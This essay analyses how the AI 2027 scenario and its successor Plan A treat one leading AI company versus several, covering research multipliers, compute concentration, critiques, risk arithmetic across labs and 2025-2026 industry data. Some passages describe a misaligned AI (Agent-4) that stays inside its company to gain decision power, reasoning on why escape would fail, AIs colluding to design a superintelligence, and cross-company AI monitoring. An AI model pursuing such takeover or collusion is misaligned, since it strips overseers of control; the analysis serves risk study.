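A scenario writer who has chosen a name, real or invented, still has to decide how far ahead the company is. Kokotajlo's team put OpenBrain in front because OpenAI seemed to be in front when they started writing. To keep it there until the end of 2027, they also have to argue that a company with the best AI can use it to build the next one faster. That argument is partly right, but it depends on assumptions about secrecy, compute and the government that readers can easily miss while following the plot.

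### How far ahead OpenBrain and Magma are

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind and keep threatening to catch up. By early 2026 several rival models match Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model, and anyone can download one of them. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it has been using internally. When its rivals close in again late that year, OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. In July 2027 the trailing American companies release systems nearly as good as what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini and keeps the full Agent-3 for itself. After two years, the American rivals are still about six months behind.

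DeepCent's position changes more. It is about six months behind in mid-2026, but after Chinese spies steal Agent-2, it narrows the gap to two months by August 2027. In the race ending, the gap widens to three months by November.

Karnofsky assumes a longer lead for Magma, with more than six months but less than two years before a rival is likely to catch up.

The length of the lead makes a big difference to what a company can do. Magma could stop for six months and still be ahead, but DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain when OpenBrain's safety team finds the evidence against Agent-4. Lifland said on AXRP that he and his co-authors spent a while trying to write a happy ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't come up with the geopolitics to make it realistic.

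With a long lead, Magma might even decide not to deploy its own model, so the second-placed company can still matter a lot. In their work on Magma, Lifland and his co-author imagined a leader with a 10% chance of building an AI that humanity could safely put in charge, and a less careful rival with a 4% chance. When the leader tests its model, the results could be bad enough more than half the time to push its chance below 4%, and it would then do better to let the rival try. They suggested that the leading laboratories agree to deploy whichever AI is the most aligned.

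### Why the lead would grow

OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's work on algorithms go 1.5 times as fast. By January 2027 an improved Agent-1 could double OpenBrain's pace, and Agent-2 triples it. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, officially because the model is dangerous, but also because the company wants to concentrate on its own research. Its rivals have to work with weaker models, so they improve more slowly.

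*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how a leading company would divide its compute as this happened. The share used to serve customers would fall from about 33% in 2024 to 13% by the end of 2027, while the share for research experiments would rise from 4% to 35%. Running the AI researchers would take only 6%, because extra researchers are of little use without chips for their experiments.

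Lifland gave other reasons on AXRP why a small lead might grow. A company with better AI gets more value from each chip, so it could offer rivals more for their chips than the chips are worth to them. It could also use its AI to lobby the government. Even if several companies were almost level, the government might mostly use one company's AI and listen to its chief executive, and that company could then probably crush the rest. Lifland called the general idea an intuition and said it might not be true.

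The research argument, at least, is weaker than it looks, because a follower gets the same help later. If two companies are identical except that one is three months behind, the follower builds each model, and gets the research speed-up from it, three months after the leader did, so it stays exactly three months behind.

In those three months, a leader with a multiplier of 1.5 does the equivalent of 4.5 months of unaided work on algorithms. With a multiplier of 25, it does 75 months' worth, or more than six years. So a lead can become far more valuable without getting longer, which is roughly what happens between OpenBrain and its American rivals.

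For the follower to stay even three months behind, it mustn't find a shortcut. For the gap to widen, the leader needs an advantage that the follower won't get when its turn comes. A story with one leading company therefore usually needs most of the following to be true:

- Rivals can't copy the leader's methods quickly. In May 2027, OpenBrain's staff still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. A spy is still sending them to Beijing. Yet two months later the American rivals are still about six months behind.
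- AI help matters early. Lifland said that the team's newer model gives AI much less effect on the speed of research before it can do all of a company's coding. If that's right, a lead in 2025 or 2026 gains value slowly, and rivals have longer to close it.
- No rival can make up for a weaker model by having many more chips.
- The government supports the leader, or at least doesn't force it to share.

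### What two months are worth

OpenBrain's short lead over DeepCent produces a large difference in their multipliers. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind, and its AIs give it a multiplier of 10. This is consistent with the two-month gap, since OpenBrain had the same multiplier in June. By August, OpenBrain's has risen to 25.

DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. We can convert that gap into ordinary research time by multiplying it by OpenBrain's multiplier, which gives 20 months with June's figure and 50 months with August's. The multiplier was rising throughout, so the right answer is somewhere in between. If it rose steadily, it averaged 17.5 and the gap is 35 months. This means OpenBrain's researchers would have needed almost three years without AI to do the work on algorithms that they did in those two months.

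DeepCent would probably need more than two months to catch up, even if OpenBrain stopped completely. If its multiplier stayed at 10, DeepCent would take 3.5 months to do 35 months of work, assuming its unaided researchers are as fast as OpenBrain's. It could catch up in two months only if its multiplier rose as quickly as OpenBrain's had. "Two months behind" means that OpenBrain was at DeepCent's current level two months ago. The lead that matters for a pause is the time DeepCent needs to reach OpenBrain's current level, which can be much longer when progress is accelerating.

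The 35 months is easy to misread, though, partly because the multiplier covers only algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to growth in compute, which AI research doesn't speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster than normal, and a multiplier of 25 makes it about 13 times faster. At those rates, the two-month gap is worth about 10 to 26 months of ordinary overall progress.

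Second, 35 months of research late in the story may achieve less than 35 months did in the early 2020s, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. On AXRP, Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI that makes research a million times faster but still achieves very little because algorithms are already almost as good as they can get. In their original timelines model, his team mistakenly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast, without allowing for discoveries getting harder.

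These diminishing returns also limit how long a lead stays valuable. In an example from *AI 2027*, with a multiplier of 100, the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every 3.65 days, but it halves only five to ten times before progress levels off. A rival two months behind would reach the same plateau two months later, and most of the gap would disappear. Before then, the leader has to find a new approach or use its advantage to get something permanent, such as its rivals' chips.

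### How concentrated the compute is

OpenBrain dominates the plot with a surprisingly small share of the world's AI compute. In August 2027, it has 20%, American companies including OpenBrain have 70% in total, and China has 10%. If America's lead is threatened, the White House has a contingency plan under which it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take the trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%.

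Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and ten equal companies score 1,000. *AI 2027* doesn't divide up the 50% of world compute that belongs to OpenBrain's American rivals, so the table assumes five companies with 10% each. It also assumes that each loses the same amount in the seizure, and that the remaining 20% of the world's compute is spread among many small users.

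| | Share before seizure | Contribution to index | Share after seizure | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 400 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Five American rivals | 10% each | 500 | 4% each | 80 |
| DeepCent | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Many small users | 20% in total | close to 0 | 20% in total | close to 0 |
| **Index** | | **about 1,000** | | **about 2,700** |

In their December 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission define a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. The index for the world's compute starts far below 1,800, but the seizure adds about 1,700 points, so the agencies would have plenty of grounds to object if OpenBrain tried to buy the datacentres instead.

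The result depends on which companies we count. If we count only American companies, OpenBrain has 29%, each rival has 14%, and the index is about 1,840, just over the threshold. The world figure seems more relevant to a race with China, but it makes the industry look less concentrated.

The assumption of five equal rivals doesn't matter much. Dean published his own forecast for the end of 2027, using OpenAI as the leader for illustration. He gave OpenAI 20%, Google's AI development 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11%, Meta 6% and China's AI development 12%, which puts the index at about 1,100. If the government moved 30 percentage points from the four American rivals to OpenAI, taking the same fraction of each rival's share, the index would again be about 2,700.

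In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 20% of the world's compute but owns only about 6%, so it has to rent the rest. Microsoft, Google and Amazon own 18% each. A real OpenBrain might therefore depend heavily on another company for compute, and that company might have its own view about who should control superintelligence.

So until the government acts, OpenBrain's dominance has to come mainly from its algorithms and the models it keeps to itself. DeepCent has 10% of the world's compute, the same as each American rival in the table, but it also has the stolen Agent-2. In the summer of 2027 it is two months behind OpenBrain, while the American rivals are about six months behind. The stolen model therefore seems to be worth several months of progress in this story.

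Compute still limits what better algorithms can do. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. Yet they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times, because they don't have enough chips for all their experiments. A rival with better access to chips could make up for some of its disadvantage in algorithms.

Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI's original lead came mostly from a head start in using far more compute than other companies. He now expects a close race, and said the team should have predicted one if they could have guessed that compute wouldn't be very concentrated. But Dean had already forecast, in a supplement the team published with the scenario, that Google would have four-fifths as much compute for AI development as the leader. By Lifland's reasoning, that forecast was evidence against a big lead.

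Dean did expect compute to become more concentrated, with the leader's share rising from about 5% in 2024 to 20% in 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* provides some early evidence for this. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are both adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. But if two companies gain on everyone else together, compute becomes more concentrated without either becoming the single leader.

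### How China gets a single leader

DeepCent is also a composite company, but the story explains how its parts come together. It begins as one of a few Chinese companies doing impressive work with limited compute. In mid-2026 the General Secretary decides to nationalize AI research and first makes the companies share information. Over the next year they merge fully under DeepCent, sharing data, methods and chips.

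The government also moves hardware to a new Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which receives more than 80% of new chips. By February 2027 the zone has 40% of China's AI compute, and by August it has more than half. DeepCent also uses almost all the rest, except for chips at sites too exposed to American cyberattacks. In Dean's similar forecast, China's share of world compute stays at about 13%, but the part used to develop advanced AI rises from 2% of the world total to 12% as the country combines its efforts.

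Critics can dispute whether Beijing would order a merger of China's AI companies, whether it could happen in a year, and whether rival teams would work well together. If the Chinese government hasn't merged the companies by the end of 2027, that part of the scenario will be wrong. The authors gave OpenBrain features of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but no event in the story brings those two companies together.

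The closest American equivalent is the plan to seize datacentres, which the President largely carries out in the slowdown ending. If he also merged the companies' staff, OpenBrain would become a composite like DeepCent. China's merger also explains DeepCent's strength better than compounding does. On its own, DeepCent is a talented company without enough chips. It becomes the main rival because the Chinese government gives it the whole country's chips and steals OpenBrain's best model for it.

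### One company and one decision

With a single leader, readers can follow one line of models from Agent-0 to Agent-5. There is one safety team to find the evidence, one memo for a whistleblower to leak, and one committee to vote on what happens next. If the government wants to control the country's most advanced AI, it has to deal with only one company.

Agent-4's plan is also simpler with one leading company. It doesn't try to escape from OpenBrain. Lifland explained on AXRP that an escaped AI might get caught, and even if it didn't, it would struggle to find enough chips to keep up with the AIs inside the leading companies, which control most of the chips. If it stays, OpenBrain's staff and then government officials hand it more and more decisions because it's so useful. Filan pointed out that this plan works best if there's only one main company. If three companies were level, an AI that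 had captured one of them might advise only a third of the government. Lifland wasn't sure, since the government might still end up trusting just one company.

Lifland also described what the team left out by having one leader. In a closer race, the public would probably see new abilities sooner, because companies couldn't keep their best models to themselves for as long. American companies would be racing each other as well as China. Several companies would write the rules for their own AIs and could check one another's power. Some of those AIs might be aligned while others weren't.

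In *AI 2027*, the American rivals can release weaker models, lobby for regulation and lose their datacentres, but none of them makes a choice that changes the ending. When OpenBrain decides what to do about Agent-4, its leaders worry that a pause would let DeepCent catch up, but they can largely ignore the other American companies because the nearest one is months further back.

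## The case for several distinct companies

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that any company in OpenBrain's position could ignore its American rivals. He reviewed *AI 2027* soon after it came out in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, speaking for himself rather than the institute. He admires the scenario, and his best guess about humanity's fate is as grim as its race ending. But he objects to lumping OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others into one company, because he says they differ notably and are "within spitting distance" of one another. He thinks their closeness alone makes it "very wrong" to depict a clear frontrunner, since the race between companies is a big part of the story.

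He is much happier with DeepCent. He expects the Chinese government to be more eager than the American one to bring its companies together, though he isn't convinced this will happen as early as mid-2026.

### What a close race changes

In Harms's version of January 2027, OpenAI may have a model like Agent-2, but its rivals are training their own and are less than two months behind. If OpenAI keeps its model secret, Google DeepMind has a comparable one ready for the public by May. OpenAI then releases its own, and everyone talks about the new ChatGPT because Google is bad at marketing. OpenBrain, by contrast, can hold Agent-2 back because nobody else has anything as good. Harms thinks real companies have to keep releasing models to attract staff and investors.

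By August he expects several companies to have a "country of geniuses", with no clear frontrunner. The American companies still don't trust one another, so China, which has pooled its researchers, might be level with them or even ahead. In October, reports of a Chinese lead push the White House to make the American companies work together, but employees' loyalty to their own companies and chief executives makes this harder. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the President only has to back one company, OpenBrain.

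Most of these changes come from having several companies close together rather than from what any company is like. The main exception is Google's poor marketing, which affects only who gets the attention. So Harms makes a better case for adding a second and third company than for giving each of them a detailed character. The added companies change his account of 2027 a good deal, but he still considers the race ending the only realistic one of the two. The number of companies would matter more to someone choosing a policy, since persuading one company to stop achieves little if two others are a few weeks behind.

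### Whether rivals can keep up

Harms expects the companies to stay close because of what he calls slipstream effects. Researchers who leave OpenAI for DeepMind take ideas with them, and non-disclosure agreements only partly prevent this. People also talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI was once clearly ahead but lost its lead, and he expects the same to keep happening to whoever is in front.

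*AI 2027* expected the gaps between companies to widen, because the company with the best model can use it to build the next one. One author defended this more cautiously in the LessWrong comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Over the previous six months, the author had come to think the race was closer than the scenario suggests, but also thought that OpenAI had been faltering and that "regression to the mean" would probably give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

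Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones, so the argument depends on what is ordinary for this industry. If OpenAI's early lead came mostly from a head start in compute, as Lifland later said, the years when it was far ahead may be the unusual ones. Even if the author is right, a lead of a couple of months is smaller than OpenBrain's in the scenario.

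Slipstream effects would probably change as AI took over the research. Someone who barely follows what Agent-3 is doing has less to pass on at a party, but each leaked secret would help a rival more. With a multiplier of 10, a rival that learned everything OpenBrain had discovered in the past month would gain about ten months of unaided research. Harms's argument is therefore strongest for 2025 and 2026, when people still do most of the work, although the scenario puts OpenBrain ahead from the beginning. The authors' argument is strongest after that period.

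*The future of AI*, a scenario by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a branch in which a leader loses its advantage roughly as Harms describes. An invented company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in mid-2027 with a huge training run. Rivals poach its researchers and learn how FrontierAI did it. Four months later OmniAI, the leading American company that lets anyone download its models, matches the breakthrough.

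The plot then depends on the difference between the two companies. OmniAI releases its model with safeguards meant to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes. In December a group of researchers gets past the safeguards, uncensored copies spread online, and hackers use these to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. If an author combined FrontierAI and OmniAI into one company that didn't publish its models, there would be no wave of attacks. If the company did publish them, it would have given away its breakthrough, and rivals wouldn't have needed to poach anyone.

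### Kirman's representative individual

Economists have argued about a similar shortcut for more than a century. The British economist Alfred Marshall invented the "representative firm" to describe supply in an industry whose firms differed. Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, recounts how critics drove the idea out of economics by arguing that it ignored important differences and couldn't account for growth. It came back as a representative individual, whose choices stand for those of everyone in the economy.

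Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, thought this individual deserved "a decent burial". He gave four reasons:

- People who each pursue their own goals consistently don't necessarily behave, as a group, like one consistent person.
- Even if one person's choices match the group's today, that person may react differently when the government changes a policy.
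- The representative may prefer one outcome to another when every person represented prefers the opposite.
- If the model fails a test, economists can't tell whether they were wrong about how people behave or wrong to treat them as one person.

A policy that Kokotajlo has suggested shows how the second problem could affect a story about AI companies. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he proposed limits on how companies use their compute, such as 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. Suppose two companies have equal amounts of compute, and one uses 10% for research while the other uses 60%. A 20% limit would leave the first company at 10% and bring the second down to 20%, for an average of 15%. An author who had combined them into one company using 35% would expect the same limit to bring research down to 20%. The second company would also go from doing six times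 as much research as the first to twice as much. That change might decide the race, and it couldn't happen in a story with only the composite.

Kirman's fourth reason applies to anyone grading a scenario. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in early 2027. If the real companies all released their best models that spring, AI 2027 might be wrong about how companies treat a dangerous model. Or it might be right about how a company with a long lead would behave, but wrong that any company would have one.

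The third reason matters less here, because scenario authors mostly forecast what companies will do and don't use a company's preferences to decide which future is better.

Kirman also complained that an economy with one individual often has no trade. A model of such an economy therefore can't help explain coordination failures such as unemployment. He noted that the economist Francis Edgeworth had at least used two representative dealers in 1881. *AI 2027* similarly has two main developers, so it can show OpenBrain and DeepCent competing and bargaining. It shows much less about whether the American companies could agree among themselves to slow down.

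The comparison with economics is imperfect because OpenBrain is supposed to be the leading company, and a leader doesn't have to be typical of its industry. Kirman's argument counts against blending several companies' habits into one company, but it doesn't show that the story should follow more than one. Economists also have a better reason to use a single representative, since they can't describe millions of consumers individually, while an author could describe four or five AI companies.

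*The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, a later paper by Jackson and Yariv, helps explain when an average is safe to use. It shows that a representative with the same kind of preferences as the group exists only under strong restrictions. One is that everyone's utility is linear in what they receive, so that a second loaf of bread is worth exactly as much as the first. Similarly, an average of the companies works if the overall risk is a weighted sum of their separate risks, but often it isn't.

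### Four laboratories

Suppose, for illustration, that four laboratories have chances of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% of a serious failure, such as losing control of a model. The average is 20%, so an author who blended the four into one would give the composite a 20% chance.

If only the leader's failure matters and each laboratory is equally likely to lead, the risk is exactly 20%. But careless laboratories may be more likely to lead, because they spend less time on testing. If the four laboratories' chances of leading are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, rising with carelessness, the risk is 26.5%. If everyone already knows which laboratory will lead, the risk is that laboratory's own, which could be anywhere from 5% to 45%.

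In a close race, a failure at any one of the four laboratories might be enough for a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four avoid failure is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.55, or about 38%, so the risk of at least one failure is about 62%. With four identical laboratories at 20% each, it would be 59%. Going from one such laboratory to four adds 39 percentage points, and making the four different adds only about three more. An author who kept the right number of companies but made them identical would therefore get much closer to the 62% figure than one who blended them into a single company.

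This result depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose instead that all four laboratories use a training method with the same hidden flaw, and that whenever a careful laboratory fails, the less careful ones fail too. The chance of at least one failure is then 45%, the same as the most careless laboratory's own risk. Four identical laboratories would all fail together, so their risk would be 20%, the same as for one, and the increase to 45% comes entirely from the differences between laboratories. Harms's slipstream effects make shared flaws more likely, since researchers who take a method to a new employer also take its flaws.

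Having several companies could also make the world safer if one trustworthy AI were enough to catch or contain the others, because a catastrophe would then require all four companies to fail.

| What leads to catastrophe | Four different laboratories | Four identical laboratories at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The leader fails, and each is equally likely to lead | 20% | 20% |
| At least one fails, independently | 62% | 59% |
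| At least one fails, with a shared flaw | 45% | 20% |
| All four fail, independently | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| All four fail, with a shared flaw | 5% | 20% |

A single composite company has a 20% risk in every row. *AI 2027* is closest to the first row, because what OpenBrain does about Agent-4 largely determines what happens to everyone. Harms's version is closer to the second or third.

### Dozens of companies in *Plan A*

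*Plan A*, the 2026 sequel, relies partly on the idea behind the last two rows. Four of its six authors also wrote *AI 2027*, but they no longer put one company far ahead. In the introduction, AI Futures Project says it doesn't expect the winner of the race "to have much of a lead" or to slow down alone for safety.

In the future that Plan A recommends, governments slow AI research and make companies publish almost all of it, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. AI becomes a commodity by the mid-2030s, with many equivalent products competing for customers. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he thinks a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. According to *Introducing Plan A*, AIs from other companies and countries also watch everything an AI does and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

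*Plan A* has many companies, but it may not keep them very distinct. If everyone can read everyone else's research, companies will probably adopt similar methods, and their AIs may then share the same flaws. Monitoring works best when the monitoring AI doesn't have the same flaws as the AI it watches.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a review of the debate about the plan, doubted that any single prompt could break through the defences of GPT, Claude, Gemini and all the other model families. But the commenter also warned that if every AI in a datacentre were misaligned, they could work together to design a superintelligence. Publishing the research makes a shared flaw easier for outsiders to find, and the plan gives them years to look. Even so, the plan depends on the companies staying different enough to catch one another's mistakes.

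The story seems to avoid company names almost entirely. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) retells the story's 90 pages chapter by chapter, and the developers appear only as "the leading US lab" or "the big labs". Real names appear in the authors' introduction and in Alexander's summary. Calling a company "the leading US lab" works much like calling it OpenBrain, with less risk that readers will think of OpenAI. But the label could refer to a different company in each chapter without anyone noticing.

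Hamamoto also describes four alternatives to the main plan. In Plan C, the leading American laboratory isn't far ahead of its rivals when it grudgingly pauses, just before fully automating its research. Its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies tell the President that they could spend 20% of their compute on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and they go back to racing. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are too far behind to put it under that kind of pressure.

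The team hasn't given up OpenBrain completely, though. According to Hamamoto, all five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely path, with estimates from 25% to 50%. In Plan D, companies race at almost full speed and spend very little on safety. The team outlines how this path begins and refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for the rest. Readers therefore get a story with a clear leader for the likeliest path, even though the team no longer expects one.

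### Giving each company a player

In the LessWrong comments, the *AI 2027* author mentioned that the team keeps the companies separate in its tabletop exercises. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, grew out of research at Cambridge and also has players run rival companies and governments.

Several companies are easier to include in an exercise than in a written story. Each player considers only one company's interests and can be surprised by what the others do. By contrast, a writer who has already decided that Google will release a model in May has to pretend not to know this when deciding what OpenAI does. Kirman wanted economists to study what happens when different individuals interact directly, and an exercise is an easy way to do that. A group can also repeat it with a different starting gap between the companies and see whether the ending changes.

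But the person playing OpenAI can only act out their own idea of OpenAI. If most players come from the same circles, 25 exercises might all repeat the same mistake. Someone also has to turn the results into a story with dates and figures. *AI 2027* drew on exercises with separate companies, but its story still has one clear leader.

### What a larger cast costs

The number of possible plots grows quickly with the number of companies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. If three companies had to make the same decision about their own models, there would be eight combinations, and with four companies there would be 16. If the four companies were identical, only the number that stopped would matter, so there would be five outcomes. Most of the extra work therefore comes from making the companies distinct.

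Authors can't give that many branches equal attention. CFG considered how fast AI improves and whether one developer or several dominate, and ended up with five scenarios with two endings each. Every scenario needed its own list of assumptions. *Plan A* has one main story and four alternatives. In the comments on its announcement, one author admitted that the alternatives have less detail and ambiguous endings. Mowshowitz points out that telling a story means choosing one path out of many, but thinks that refusing to tell one would be clearly worse.

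Including more companies also requires more guesses, because each needs its own finances, security, relationship with the government and view of how dangerous its models are. Suppose an author thinks there is a 40% chance of a single leader and a 60% chance of three companies in a close race, and can predict any one company's big decision with 70% accuracy. The story with one leader has a 28% chance of being right about both the cast and the decision (0.4 × 0.7). With three companies, the author has to predict three decisions correctly, so the chance falls to about 21% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), assuming the decisions are independent. An author looking for the most likely single story could therefore reasonably write about one leader while believing that a close race was more likely.

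That is a reasonable defence of OpenBrain as a forecast, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what to do in a close race. A large set of competing scenarios, some of them predictions and others proposals, might help. Thomas Larsen, the first-named author of *Plan A*, calls for one in a post for AI Futures Project. He argues that a plan's contradictions tend to stay hidden until somebody has worked through it concretely.

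Authors could test their choice of companies in the same way, without rewriting a whole scenario. They could start from the committee's vote on Agent-4 in October 2027, add two American companies, each a month behind OpenBrain, and write only the next three months. If OpenBrain stopped and one of the others carried on with an equally dangerous model, the slowdown ending would need a different explanation for how humanity survives.

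## Whether one company leads in 2025 and 2026

OpenBrain has the best models, more compute than any other AI developer, and enough revenue to help pay for both. In the real industry, one company could have the best models while another has more chips and a third earns more, so it makes sense to check each measure separately.

### Who had the best public model

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gives new models the same set of tests and combines the results into one score, its Intelligence Index. OpenAI probably had the top score for most of 2025. Aigazine, a news site, reported from the firm's data that OpenAI's models stayed ahead through late 2025 but their lead had shrunk. That account is second-hand, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top score on at least one broad index after its release in November. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote in its review of the year that there was "no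 consolidation of the race in 2025".

Anthropic was in front by the middle of 2026. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings on 7 June, has Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 57.3, so OpenAI was behind by less than a third of the gap between Anthropic's last two models. Google's score was almost the same as that of Opus 4.7, but Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, two months before Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Google's low place in June may mostly mean that it was due to release a new model.

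On 6 August Artificial Analysis still ranked Anthropic first, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 63. On 28 October it ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, although only selected users had access to that model. Three weeks later it ranked another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably leaving out Carbon. So first place went from OpenAI to Anthropic to Google in about a year, and the leader could easily have changed at other times between these dates.

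The rise from 61.4 in June to 63 in August isn't a good measure of progress. On 16 June Artificial Analysis upgraded three of the tests in its index, dropped another and gave more weight to tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own. Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests changed.

A close race between public models doesn't by itself contradict *AI 2027*, in which rivals catch up with OpenBrain's public models more than once. But OpenBrain always retakes the lead in the scenario, whereas in 2026 Google took first place from Anthropic, which had taken it from OpenAI.

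### Two companies with OpenBrain's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The last column of the table shows each median divided by 16 million, Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI compute running worldwide at the time.

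| | Median estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

If companies took longer to install their chips, the world total could be as low as 12 million, and every share would be a third higher. Epoch AI is especially unsure about Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies also use their chips for other things.

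Dean's forecast has the leading company rising from about 5% in 2024 to OpenBrain's 20% in 2027, which on a straight line would put it at about 10% at the end of 2025. OpenAI was therefore on schedule or a little ahead. Its distance from the next company doesn't match, however. OpenAI's median is only 10% higher than Google DeepMind's, and the ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have had more.

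*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $40 billion of compute costs and a peak power draw of 6 gigawatts in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, and its spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If those forecasts are right, both companies are now roughly the size of OpenBrain.

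The same article includes a simple projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and grow a third faster than everyone else. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years. If they split it evenly, each would have 20% by the middle of 2028, the same share as OpenBrain. Compute would then be very concentrated, but no single company would lead.

One deal resembles the seizure of rivals' datacentres in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 datacentre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic paid for access to the chips, though, as Lifland thought a company with better AI could afford to do. xAI also kept most of Colossus 2 and planned to expand it a lot, so it was still competing.

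AI compute is also more concentrated among its owners than among AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google alone owned about a quarter, a larger share than OpenBrain has at any point before the seizure, but it used much of this for cloud customers and products such as recommendations.

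### Revenue and valuation

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has $35 billion in revenue in 2026. Anthropic made almost that much in the first nine months of the year. Its revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second (Blodget, 2026, *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*), then $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic's revenue for the year will be about $50 billion.

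OpenAI's total takes more guesswork:

- In spring it was making about $2 billion a month, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* (2026), which suggests a first quarter of nearly $6 billion.
- The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes an increase of nearly 50% on the second quarter, which must therefore have brought in about $7 billion.
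- Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, puts annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. That would mean about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter.

These add up to about $35 billion, which is OpenBrain's figure. If the fourth quarter is no better than the third, the total will be nearer $33 billion. So the company with sales closest to OpenBrain's is the second-largest, and the largest has sales well above OpenBrain's.

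The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because when customers buy AI through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything they pay and OpenAI counts only the share it receives. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) point out this difference and put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August, about half of a generative AI market that was approaching $200 billion.

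Anthropic is the better match on valuation. In *AI 2027* the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. According to Forlini, its shares were trading 45% above the offering price on 4 December, which would make the company worth about $2.2 trillion.

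### China's companies are still separate

In *AI 2027*, Beijing starts to merge China's AI companies in the middle of 2026, and the group that DeepCent leads soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute. The real companies were still competing then. On 7 June Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max scored 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, MiniMax's best model 54.7, Xiaomi's 53.8 and DeepSeek's 51.5. Willison (2026) noted that by 17 August new or updated models from DeepSeek and Z.ai were level at 53. Alibaba was a point behind with a model that had less than a fiftieth as many parameters as DeepSeek's. In the autumn Moonshot and Alibaba launched new flagship models.

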